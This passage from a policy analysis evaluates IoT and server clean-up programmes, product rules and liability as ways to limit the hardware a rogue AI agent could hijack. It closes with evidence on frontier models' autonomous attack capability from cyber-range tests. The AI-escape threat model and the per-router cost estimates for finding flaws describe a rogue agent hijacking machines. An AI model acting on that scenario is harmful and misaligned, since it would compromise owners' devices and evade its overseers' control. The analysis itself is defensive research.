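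New members could account for that second improvement. If 4,000 organisations had 12 exploitable services each, and the 3,791 newcomers had only four each when they joined, the average would fall to 8.1 without anyone closing a service. Following the same organisations throughout avoids this problem. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* does so for nearly 3,500 organisations that enrolled before April 2022, and also reports progress. But the number of known exploited flaws was already falling before CISA published the goals it was evaluating.

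Households are much harder to reach. Researchers in Japan tested how people react to an official email about an insecure device, and Kaori Takashima presented the results (高嶋 (2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*). Only 5% of participants said the warning had caught their attention. Just under half of the others had noticed it, and 89% of those took it for junk mail or thought it didn't concern them. Of the people who read the warning, 83% found it suspicious. Internet providers told the researchers that business customers respond quickly, and that people can't act on a warning that doesn't identify the device.

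### Cutting the customer off

An internet provider can alert customers to an infected device by blocking most of their internet access. Çetin and colleagues worked with a European provider that did this to homes with Mirai infections. When someone in a quarantined home tried to open a website, they saw a page about the infection and how to remove it. Only 41 websites still worked, including webmail, online banks and sources of security software. Customers could restore the connection themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option after two further quarantines within 30 days. Anyone who did nothing got the connection back after 30 days.

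Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email or no warning. They also followed two groups of infected customers on the same provider's other networks, who received no warnings.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
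| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine raised the share of infections cleaned up by about 18 percentage points over the control group, and email had no detectable effect. The groups were small, so the true benefit of quarantine could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 points. Without the control group, the provider could have claimed that quarantine cleaned up 92% of infections and email 77%.

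Many infections disappeared on their own because Mirai usually doesn't survive a restart. In the control group, 37% of infections were visible only once or twice and disappeared within an hour. Business customers probably restart their equipment less often, which would explain why a smaller share of their infections disappeared on their own. This should also happen much less often with newer malware such as XCPE, which reinstalls itself after a restart. The Mirai trial can't show whether a quarantine programme would then prevent more infections from lasting, or fail because customers don't know how to remove the malware.

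The researchers also had to decide when an infection was over. They could observe an infected device only when it contacted one of their sensors, so a quiet device might look clean. They therefore watched for another 21 days and counted any customer who reappeared as still infected. Without those extra days, they would have wrongly counted 34 customers, about 15% of those in the study, as successes.

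Reinfection was surprisingly rare. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of Mirai again in the next five months. But when the researchers restarted vulnerable devices in a laboratory and put them back online, six of the seven were reinfected, on average within two to 47 minutes. Some customers may have left the device unplugged or reset their router in a way that blocked outside access. That wouldn't explain why the control group's infections didn't return either, and the researchers say they have no satisfactory answer.

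Quarantine probably also lowered the compromise rate. The number of the provider's consumer customers with a visible Mirai infection fell from around 150 a day to fewer than 80 by the end of the trial, while infections elsewhere stayed roughly level. But the trial did not randomise whole networks, so something else about this provider might have caused part of the fall. The provider was also working from a list that covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see on a typical day, so a more complete list might have produced a larger reduction.

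The main obstacle to quarantine is its cost to the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk. Of the 97 customers quarantined before the trial, 18 said they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. A provider that wants to keep its customers has little reason to quarantine them to protect other people. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantine as effective but costly, and notes that many exploited devices are the providers' own routers.

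Quarantine also depends on detecting the infection. Mirai can be detected because it scans the internet for more devices to infect, but a TV box that only relays a proxy customer's traffic may look like any other box streaming video.

### National clean-up centres and the Conficker worm

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, is a useful test of national campaigns because its creators soon lost control of it. Defenders registered the internet domains that infected machines contacted for instructions, and from 2009 they could count the machines that still contacted them. Microsoft had already released a patch. Changes in the number of infections after the peak therefore depended mainly on how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers.

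*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared how fast infections fell in 62 countries over almost six years. Several of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and helped customers with the clean-up. After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. The countries with centres were spread throughout this range, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them and the rest (p = 0.54).

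The comparison is strong evidence that the centres had no large effect, but with only about seven of them, it could have missed a modest benefit. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed on the Conficker data, but the providers may have ignored it because nobody controlled the worm any more. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and in many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. The campaigns apparently didn't reach the owners who most needed help.

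Reassigned addresses distorted the counts, as they later did with Kimwolf. A Dutch customer could keep the same address for months, while a German customer typically got a new one every 24 hours. Counting addresses over a week would therefore make Germany look much more heavily infected than it was. Asghari and colleagues instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but allows a fair comparison over time.

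A change of address can also make a failed clean-up look successful. If a campaign warns the owner of an infected device in Germany and checks the same address two days later, the device will probably have moved to another address and appear fixed. Çetin and colleagues avoided this error because the provider told them which addresses each customer had used.

Differences in software explained more of the variation in infection rates than the centres did. At the peak, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable Windows user as countries with low rates, after allowing for their general level of technological development. People with unlicensed copies often switch off updates because they fear an update will disable the software. The link is only a correlation, but it suggests that automatic updates protect more machines than campaigns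 that ask owners to act.

Finland is the most encouraging case for national programmes. It has had a system for notifying owners since 2005 and has kept its infection rate low for years. Asghari and colleagues attribute the low rate to the system's persistence, though a wealthy country with little unlicensed software would probably have done fairly well anyway.

### What Japan's scans changed

Japan has gone further than the other countries in the study by looking for weak devices before anyone infects them. A legal change in November 2018 gave this job to the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which has scanned the country's devices since February 2019 under a programme called NOTICE. It tries easily guessed passwords on routers, cameras and other equipment. When one works, NICT informs the internet provider, which warns the customer. By December 2025,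 96 providers and ten manufacturers were taking part.

In April 2025, the programme covered about 125 million addresses. Of these, 14,667 (about 0.012%) led to devices with guessable passwords, and 4,119 led to devices with serious flaws in their built-in software. At most 1,011 addresses a day (about 0.0008%) showed signs of a Mirai infection. Masashi Eto, who directs the centre that runs the scans, gave these results to a government committee (衛藤 (2025), in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*).

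Eto reports that the number of weak devices fell significantly after warnings began but that the decline slowed after a while. He compares the remaining devices to *neyuki*, the snow that stays on the ground all winter. The largest reductions came when a company dealt with one kind of device itself:

| Device | What the company did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router built into apartment walls | Internet provider blocked access from outside | 17,198 vulnerable | 1,685, and later 448 |
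| Japanese maker's home router | Maker issued an update while NOTICE warned owners | About 6,000 spreading malware | About 2,000 |
| Router supplied by an internet provider | Provider installed the maker's fix | More than 4,000 with a guessable login | Repair completed in about two months |
| Industrial flow meter | Installer secured the equipment | Not reported | None found |

The apartment routers are the most convincing case. Their number had been rising, but it fell by about 90% when the provider blocked outside access, and was down 97% by the last count. There was no comparison group, but a natural decline is unlikely to have begun so abruptly. Blocking outside access doesn't remove the flaw, so an intruder already inside the home network, as Kimwolf's operators were, might still exploit it.

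NICT's infection counts cover only Mirai, so they could overstate progress. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), from Japan's national incident-response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes Japanese machines that scan the internet for devices with an old remote-login service. The share with Mirai's characteristics fell to around 30% by March 2026, but JPCERT/CC found that the others were compromised too. A count of Mirai alone would have recorded the change as a clean-up, although part of it was a switch to other malware.

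A low Mirai count is also weak evidence about residential proxy networks, which gained many Japanese addresses in the autumn of 2026. Many of these addresses may belong to phones with bandwidth-sharing apps or to TV boxes behind a router, and NOTICE's scans would not normally find either kind of device.

### Rules for new products

Product rules can prevent insecure devices from entering homes. Only Japan seems to have published data that help assess whether such a rule works. Since 2019, it has required new internet-connected equipment to have a login, a way to install updates, and either a different password on each unit or a prompt to change the initial one. In the December 2025 data, fewer than 10% of the devices with guessable passwords were models released after the rule took effect. Takashima says in a presentation that this proves the rule effective.

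The share of weak devices that are newer models doesn't show how well the rule worked, because it also depends on how many newer devices are in use. Suppose post-2019 models make up 10% of the weak devices in Japan. If they also make up half of all devices in use, a newer device is only a ninth as likely to be weak as an older one. But if they make up only 10% of devices in use, newer and older devices are equally likely to be weak. The first assumption is surely closer to the truth after six years, so the rule probably helped, but NICT hasn't published the share of devices in use that are newer models, which is needed to calculate how much. Manufacturers might also have improved their passwords without a rule.

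The scans did reveal a weakness in the rule. By January 2025, NICT had found 57 newer models with guessable passwords, and 45 of them had official certification. Some let the owner postpone changing the password, and others accepted weak ones. The Japanese government is now revising the rule.

California and the United Kingdom have stricter password rules. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2020, a device that people can log in to from outside the home network must either have a unique password or make the user set a new one before first use, so letting the user postpone the change wouldn't comply. British rules in force since April 2024 require each device to have a unique password or one that the user chooses. Manufacturers must also provide a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, though that period can be short.

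Since August 2025, the European Union's radio-equipment rules have required most internet-connected wireless products to avoid harming networks and, where relevant, to protect personal data and guard against fraud. Manufacturers' main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 2027 and include fixing flaws throughout a product's support period, which must normally last at least five years. The Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. Regulators enforce these requirements separately from the EU's product liability rules, which let injured people sue.

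No published study seems to have measured how the Californian, British or European rules affect compromise rates. It is too early to measure the effect of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. California's law has been in force long enough, but manufacturers often sell the same model everywhere, so comparing California with other states might not reveal the law's effect. The best test would compare devices of the same type made before and after a rule took effect, and count how many of each are in use.

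Even a perfect rule would not change the devices already in homes, which owners replace slowly. A five-year minimum for updates could also leave a router that its owner keeps for ten years without updates for the last five.

### Cleaning and patching from a distance

When police control a botnet's servers, they can sometimes instruct the malware to delete itself. Police in several countries took over Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers, in January 2021, and that April they used it to send an update that uninstalled the malware. The computers' owners didn't have to do anything, so the operation also cleaned the machines of people who would have ignored a warning. But by November criminals were rebuilding Emotet.

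Deleting malware usually leaves the flaw that let it in. In December 2023, the FBI used court orders to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that a Chinese state hacking group was using. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The FBI also changed the routers' settings to keep the hackers out, but the Justice Department warned that a restart would undo this and leave them open to reinfection. Reports on such operations usually count the devices cleaned on the day. Measuring the reinfection rate, or any lasting change in the compromise rate, would require checking the same devices again months later.

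A shutdown command can also miss many devices. In 2023, somebody sent one to Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders, but a significant part of it was still active nearly two years later.

An update from the manufacturer is better because it closes the flaw. The number of Japanese home routers spreading malware fell by two-thirds within weeks of the maker's update. Updates work best when devices install them automatically, and they are impossible when the maker has disappeared or was responsible for the malware. Among the routers the FBI dealt with, for example, the models that most needed patching were those whose makers had stopped issuing patches.

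### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the mechanisms by how much confidence the evidence deserves, which isn't the same as how well they work.

| Rank | Mechanism | Best evidence | Effect | Outcome and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning server operators | Randomised trial, 1,359 websites | 48.9% fixed, against 4.3% without a warning | Sites fixed after one month |
| 2 | Quarantine by the internet provider | Randomised trial, 123 homes | 92% clean, against 74% without a warning | Infections gone after 14 days, with 21 more days of checks |
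| 2 | Emailing households | The same trial | 77% clean, against 74% without a warning | The same |
| 3 | Repair or blocking by a company | Before-and-after counts in Japan | 67–97% fewer affected devices | One model at a time, over weeks or months |
| 4 | National clean-up centres | Comparison of 62 countries | None visible | Infections over almost six years |
| 5 | Government scanning and warnings | CISA's own counts | 49% fixed | No comparison group |
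| 6 | Password rules for new products | Age of weak devices in Japan | Fewer than 10% are newer models | No count of all devices in use |
| 7 | Remote deletion of malware | Official announcements | Hundreds of routers in one case | Devices cleaned, usually with no later count |

The Japanese repairs are stronger evidence than the comparison of countries because the timing of the falls makes the cause fairly clear, while the national centres differed in many ways that Asghari and colleagues couldn't control for. Both are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the two trials are narrow. One concerned websites rather than devices, and the other took place in a single provider's network with malware that often disappears by itself.

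### Whether the reductions are large enough

The blocking of Japan's apartment routers was 97% successful, above the 95% threshold, but it covered only one model, which a single provider could reach. If such models made up a tenth of hijackable devices, the same success rate across all of them would shrink the pool by just under 10%. Shrinking the pool by 95% at that rate would require similar programmes for 98% of the devices, including no-name TV boxes whose makers won't cooperate.

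Quarantine also falls short. It cut the median infection time from 66 hours to 26. If the average infection time fell by the same proportion and new infections continued at the same pace, about 61% fewer devices would be infected at any time. That would just reach the earlier example's lowest threshold, 60%, which applies when most devices are switched off or controlled by rivals. But reaching it would require every provider to adopt quarantine, and the one that tried it recorded a fall of about half. Some of the cleaned devices would also still be hijackable.

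Conficker's decline of 37% a year looks more promising over a longer period, since at that rate 90% of infections would be gone after five years and 95% after six and a half. However, nobody controlled those infections, they were on computers that people replace more often than routers, and the decline began only after the worm had run out of machines to infect. New cheap TV boxes and cameras that can be hijacked are still coming onto the market.

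No programme for household devices has produced the reductions that premise 3 requires, and those that came closest depended on companies that control the equipment. Premise 3 is much more likely to hold for GPU servers, because each one secured reduces the number of copies that could run. If warnings led the operators of 49% of the exposed servers to secure them, and those servers had an average share of the suitable GPUs, the middle estimate of 4,800 copies would fall to about 2,450. If hosting companies blocked servers as effectively as the Japanese provider's first step did, the estimate would instead fall to about 480.

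Those figures are based on the assumption that AI server operators behave like German website operators, or that hosting companies act like a Japanese internet provider. Without prompting, operators of vulnerable Ollama servers have fixed almost none of them. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of warnings to operators of exposed AI servers, although it would cost little more than the German trial and hosting companies already know which customers to contact.

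## What liability could add

Liability could lead companies that own or host many machines to harden them much more, but it would barely affect households. Under Buterin's rule, keeping an old router would have an expected cost of about $5 a year, less than the yearly cost of a new one. For a large cloud company, the expected cost of leaving its customers' servers open to hijacking could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

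### Rare catastrophes and everyday harm

Buterin's rule applies only when an AI hijacks equipment in the course of a catastrophe. Decades might pass without a case, so owners would see nobody pay and insurers would have no claims to base their prices on.

A liability rule for everyday harm would make an owner pay when, for example, a criminal uses her camera to help knock a shop's website offline. Such cases are common, but each owner's share of the damage is tiny. If 100,000 devices together cause $1 million of damage, each owner's share is $10, and no shop will sue 100,000 people for $10 each. Liability for everyday harm therefore makes more sense for a company that made or controls many of the devices.

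### What a household would expect to pay

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI hijacks 2 million of 200 million vulnerable devices and uses them to do $100 billion of damage. If the owners of the hijacked devices split the bill equally, each owes $50,000. A given owner's chance of getting this bill is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000 a year, so her expected cost is $5 a year.

If an owner faces a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $50,000 liability bill, her expected cost is $5 a year. A new $100 router that lasts five years costs $20 a year, so she will keep the old one if she cares only about her own expected costs. She might still install an update or switch off remote administration, because both are free. Someone who dreads the bill might pay more than $5 a year to avoid it, but many people would ignore such a small risk.

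Let *p* be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* the damage, *V* the number of vulnerable devices, *n* the number hijacked and *W* the most an owner can pay. Her expected cost is

*p* × (*n*/*V*) × min(*H*/*n*, *W*).

If owners can pay their full share, *n* cancels out and the cost is *pH*/*V*. If they can't, the result depends heavily on how many devices the AI used:

| Change from the first example | Expected yearly cost if owners can pay in full | If an owner can pay at most $10,000 |
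|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $1 |
| Yearly chance of 0.1% | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Damage of $1 trillion | $50 | $1 |
| 20 million devices hijacked | $5 | $5 |
| 20,000 devices hijacked | $5 | $0.01 |
| Only 20 million devices vulnerable | $50 | $10 |

The last row shows a strength of liability. In the earlier threshold example, one owner's hardening made no difference to the agent, so she had little reason to do it. Under Buterin's rule, securing her device spares her a share of the bill even if the AI takes a neighbour's device instead. As more owners secure their devices, the expected cost for the rest rises. If owners could pay in full, it would pass $20 a year once fewer than 50 million vulnerable devices remained. But the first 150 million devices would have to become secure while the expected cost was still below the price of replacement.

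The owner's incentive to harden her device also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, hardening saves her money only if it keeps the AI out. If it works 70% of the time, it saves her $3.50 of the $5 on average. Under negligence, she has a stronger incentive because taking reasonable care saves her the full $5 even if the AI gets in. A court would then have to decide whether using an eight-year-old router is careless.

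All of this assumes investigators can find the hijacked devices afterwards. If they find only a tenth of them, and each owner pays only for her device's share of the damage, the expected cost falls to 50 cents.

### GPU clusters and their hosts

Suppose the AI instead uses 100 GPU clusters out of 10,000 vulnerable ones, which is the middle guess for the number of exposed Ray clusters. Each operator would owe $1 billion, so the expected cost of leaving a cluster open is $100,000 a year. For a small company that can pay at most $20 million before going bankrupt, the expected cost is $2,000 a year. Either amount would justify the few hours it takes to add a login or a firewall rule.

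But if the AI needs only one cluster, the cluster's operator owes the whole $100 billion, and the small company's expected cost is just $20 a year. Concentrating liability in this way increases what the operator owes without giving it more money to pay.

The small company already has a better reason to secure its cluster than $2,000 a year. If an intruder took a tenth of a cluster worth $3 million a year in rent, like one in the second ShadowRay campaign, the owner would lose about $25,000 of computing time a month. Owners left their clusters open anyway, probably because many didn't know the clusters were exposed, and a larger penalty wouldn't fix that.

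Liability looks much more useful when it falls on the company that hosts the cluster. Buterin's wording covers owners as well as operators, so a cloud company could be liable for hardware that its customer configured badly. If one company hosted 3,000 of the 10,000 vulnerable clusters, it could expect to host about 30 of the 100 hijacked ones and would owe $30 billion. Its expected cost would be $300 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of scanning and many calls to customers. It might respond by moving the servers into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law prevented that.

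The same applies to an internet provider that owns its customers' routers. If it has 10 million vulnerable routers, each with an expected cost of $5 a year, its total expected cost is $50 million a year. It can often update them all itself.

### What insurance would change

An insurer could pay a bill that would bankrupt the owner, which would raise the household's expected cost from $1 back to the full $5. But if every household pays the same premium, an owner saves nothing by updating her router. She keeps the incentive to update only if the insurer checks the device and charges less for a safe one.

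Insurers do make such checks on companies. Geneva Association (2026), a report from the insurance industry's research body, describes insurers that require basic security measures, scan clients' systems from outside and warn them about new flaws. It also describes proposals for contracts that would account for the harm one company's weak security does to others, but no insurer sells these yet. Buterin's rule would need contracts of this kind, since the damage falls mostly on strangers.

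The loss could also be too large for insurers to cover. According to EC-Council University's *Cyber Insurance Is Reshaping Security Requirements*, the reinsurer Munich Re projects a global cyber-insurance market of $16.3 billion in 2025–26. An average loss of $1 billion a year would fit within that, but the whole $100 billion would come at once, and it is about six times the size of the market. Cybersecurity Dive reports that insurers already worry that a single large event could wipe out their industry. They would probably exclude an AI catastrophe or cap what they pay for one.

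Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on American law, suggests that government-backed collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, might eventually cover catastrophic AI risks. It also argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such risks, because managers tend to ignore losses that extreme. Liability would give companies no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

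### How companies responded to breach laws

Nobody has tested a rule like Buterin's. The closest evidence comes from American breach-notification laws, which require a company to tell people when someone steals their data. Disclosure exposes the company to lawsuits and bad publicity, so these laws should give companies more reason to secure their systems.

California passed the first of these laws in 2002. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, compared the web-server software of 213,810 companies inside and outside the state. He found that the law led Californian companies to run software that was 1.8–2.8% newer. In one of his estimates, the difference was about ten days. For companies with very popular websites, it was about a month. The true effect may be larger, because his comparison group included some companies outside California that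 had Californian customers and so were also covered by the law.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches from 2005 to 2019, while the other states were passing similar laws. They found no significant fall in the number of breaches or stolen records, even in states that let residents sue. This is limited evidence about liability for two reasons. Residents could sue over late notification, not poor security. The laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet about, which could hide a real improvement, although the result was the same when Vaaler and Greenwood left out breaches they knew of only from state attorneys general.

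Identity theft fell at first. In an early study, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a 6.1% reduction. Vaaler and Greenwood found a reduction of about 5% for 2005–2010 but no significant effect over their full study period. The early fall may have come from customers cancelling their cards in time rather than from better security.

Other studies are more favourable to liability. Bockstedt (2019) studied breaches from 2005 to 2016 and found that the provisions that make a breach more expensive had a deterrent effect. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that companies in states with stricter laws increased their cyber-related investment. But companies can also prepare for the expense of a breach without preventing it. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that companies held more cash after the laws passed.

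Bad publicity may also cost companies less than lawmakers expected. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) examined sales at Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain, after a large data breach and found no loss of revenue.

Lawsuits over data breaches have become more common. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) counted 391 American complaints in 2021 that mentioned a data breach, and 1,278 in 2023. Some of that rise comes from a few incidents that each produced many complaints, including two that together led to 279 federal complaints. The most common dispute is whether the plaintiffs suffered an injury that gives them the right to sue. The count measures companies' exposure to lawsuits, and nobody seems to have measured whether the extra lawsuits improved their security.

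Companies react more clearly when criminals attack them. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not reported any. The victims used an average of 1.31 of four core types of security product in 2018 and 1.91 in 2022, while the average among the others fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.37. Some organisations may not have set up their products properly, and customers and insurers may also have put pressure on the victims. Still, companies seem to learn more from experience than from the law, and they have no experience to learn from when a rule applies only after a catastrophe.

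The evidence on insurance requirements is thinner. Barracuda's *Survey surfaces how insurance drives cybersecurity investments* (2024) reports that 95% of 300 decision-makers said they had to invest in identity security before they could get insurance, but the company that ran the survey sells identity-security products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) says that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent it, and that many small businesses have no cyber insurance.

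These studies suggest that moderate legal exposure changes security a little, and more at large companies. They don't rule out a strong response to a much larger penalty, since none of the laws exposed a company to a $1 billion bill.

### The EU's liability rule for makers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software. The owner of a hijacked router owes nothing under this law. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

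Several provisions suit hijacked devices well. A maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. It also can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold, if the defect comes from a missing security update the maker could have supplied. A court must presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When the maker is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, and in some cases so is the warehouse company that ships the goods or the online marketplace that sold them. That could help with no-name TV boxes, whose makers are hard to sue.

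Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A company whose website is knocked offline has no claim, though a patient injured when an attack shuts down a hospital's equipment might. The directive therefore gives makers no extra reason to secure their products against most of the everyday damage that botnets do.

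It also applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless somebody substantially modifies them (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Buterin's rule would cover every old router as soon as it became law. The EU's approach puts the cost on a company that can fix millions of devices at once, but it will take years to reach most of the devices in use.

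### How far one country's law reaches

A court can collect from owners in its own country much more easily than from owners abroad, and most hijacked household devices are abroad whichever country passes the law. Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS* puts 14.63% of the Kimwolf botnet's TV boxes in Brazil, 12.71% in India and 9.58% in the United States. If an American law secured every American box, the botnet would shrink by less than a tenth. The nine most affected countries together had about 60% of the boxes. That matches the lowest threshold in the earlier example, so reaching it would take a law that worked perfectly in all nine. No EU country was among the 13 most affected, and the whole EU can't have had more than about a third of the boxes.

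European rules for manufacturers can also improve security outside Europe, because a company that makes a device more secure for the European market may sell the same device in Brazil. But the rules don't help with cheap devices that aren't sold in Europe.

Servers are more concentrated. There seems to be no public count of exposed GPU servers by location, so the nearest substitute is a count of the servers that criminals use to control botnets. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025* lists 5,040 of these in the United States, 3,371 in China and 2,104 in the Netherlands. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) puts the world total at over 21,000. The United States had about 24% of that total, and the seven EU countries in the top 20 together had about 25%. Criminals choose these servers partly because their hosts ignore complaints, so GPU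 servers may be distributed quite differently.

### The case for liability anyway

Buterin prefers liability mainly because it doesn't depend on predicting the danger. He contrasts it with SB 1047, a California bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, a Chinese company trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Security rules can go out of date in the same way. A rule requiring strong router passwords would not have stopped Kimwolf, which got into homes through proxy software. Buterin's rule would make owners liable however the AI got in, and it would cover laboratory equipment and old cameras as well as servers.

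That generality is less useful to insurers, who have to forecast the attack to set a price, and to households, who don't know which of their devices is the weak one. But the law doesn't need to change every owner's behaviour if it changes the behaviour of the companies that supply them. Buterin similarly argues that although some AI users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the average customer could, so developers would still want to sell products that protect customers from liability. Router makers and hosting companies would have the same reason to compete on security. Krebs on Security reports that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and corporate networks, whose owners have technical staff and, if they are companies, insurers to answer to.

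Liability would help most at cloud companies. The biggest ones hosted 32% of the open Ollama servers that SentinelLABS studied. If they also hosted 32% of the GPUs available to intruders, and liability led them to block access to 90% of those, the middle estimate of 4,800 copies would fall to about 3,400. Most of the largest cloud companies are American, so US law alone might achieve much of this reduction. Smaller hosts, enthusiasts and companies that run their own servers would hold the other two-thirds of the capacity, and they are harder to find and less able to pay.

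## Whether hardened devices would resist capable AI agents

An owner who wants to avoid liability will usually change a password, install updates and close services that strangers don't need. These steps would stop most of the attacks that AI agents carry out today, but probably not attacks by the most capable agents of late 2026, which can find weaknesses without being told about them. Premise 5, that hardened machines would resist the agents in question, therefore holds for weak agents but is doubtful for strong ones.

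### Known weaknesses and new ones

Most present botnets, including Mirai, TheMoon and Kimwolf, get in through weaknesses that defenders already know about. Fixing known weaknesses keeps these botnets out.

Even a fully updated device is vulnerable to an attacker who discovers a flaw that its maker hasn't found. Tailoring an attack to one target has taken skilled people a lot of time, so they have mostly attacked valuable targets. An agent that could do the same work cheaply might also attack less valuable devices, such as cameras.

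So far, attackers using AI agents have mostly used simpler methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous security-testing tools, some of them free to download. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed interfaces, and didn't need published flaws that owners had failed to patch. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC believes the tools have made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving attackers new abilities.

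These incidents are good evidence that ordinary hardening would help now, but only weak evidence that it would keep working, because an attacker who can guess a password has no reason to try harder methods.

Some break-ins also have little to do with the device. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, which software updates don't prevent.

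### What agents could do by the end of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. After an earlier test, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

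AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that blocks suspicious activity. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it. The model starts without a login and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the range.

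| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than AISI intended because a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, the systems lacked recent updates, and no human or AI defender responded to alerts. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.

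Two of these caveats matter less for household devices, because nobody watches a home router for alerts either, and an agent running an open-weight model can remove the model's safeguards. The head start matters more, because the result is good evidence of what an agent can do inside a network but much weaker evidence of whether it can get in from the internet.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

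Tests on commercial products are more relevant to whether a hardened device would resist attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% and 30%.

No published test seems to measure how well current AI models find new flaws in router firmware, the software built into a router. Routers are unlikely to resist attack much better than other products. People already find flaws in them without much help, sometimes long after the maker has stopped issuing fixes. A flaw also works on every router of the same model that runs the same software. If finding one cost $429, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run, and 100,000 of those routers were in use, the search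 would cost less than half a cent per router.

OpenAI uses a similar test for its own models. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it classified Astra as Critical the next month. Premise 5 doesn't cover an agent that fits this definition.

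A rogue agent on hijacked hardware would probably have to use an open-weight model. Haigh cites an AISI finding that open-weight models are 4–6 months behind the best private models, and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Those models may not fit on one GPU at first. But AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 34-fold in two years, well within the life of a router bought today.

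### From disclosure to attack

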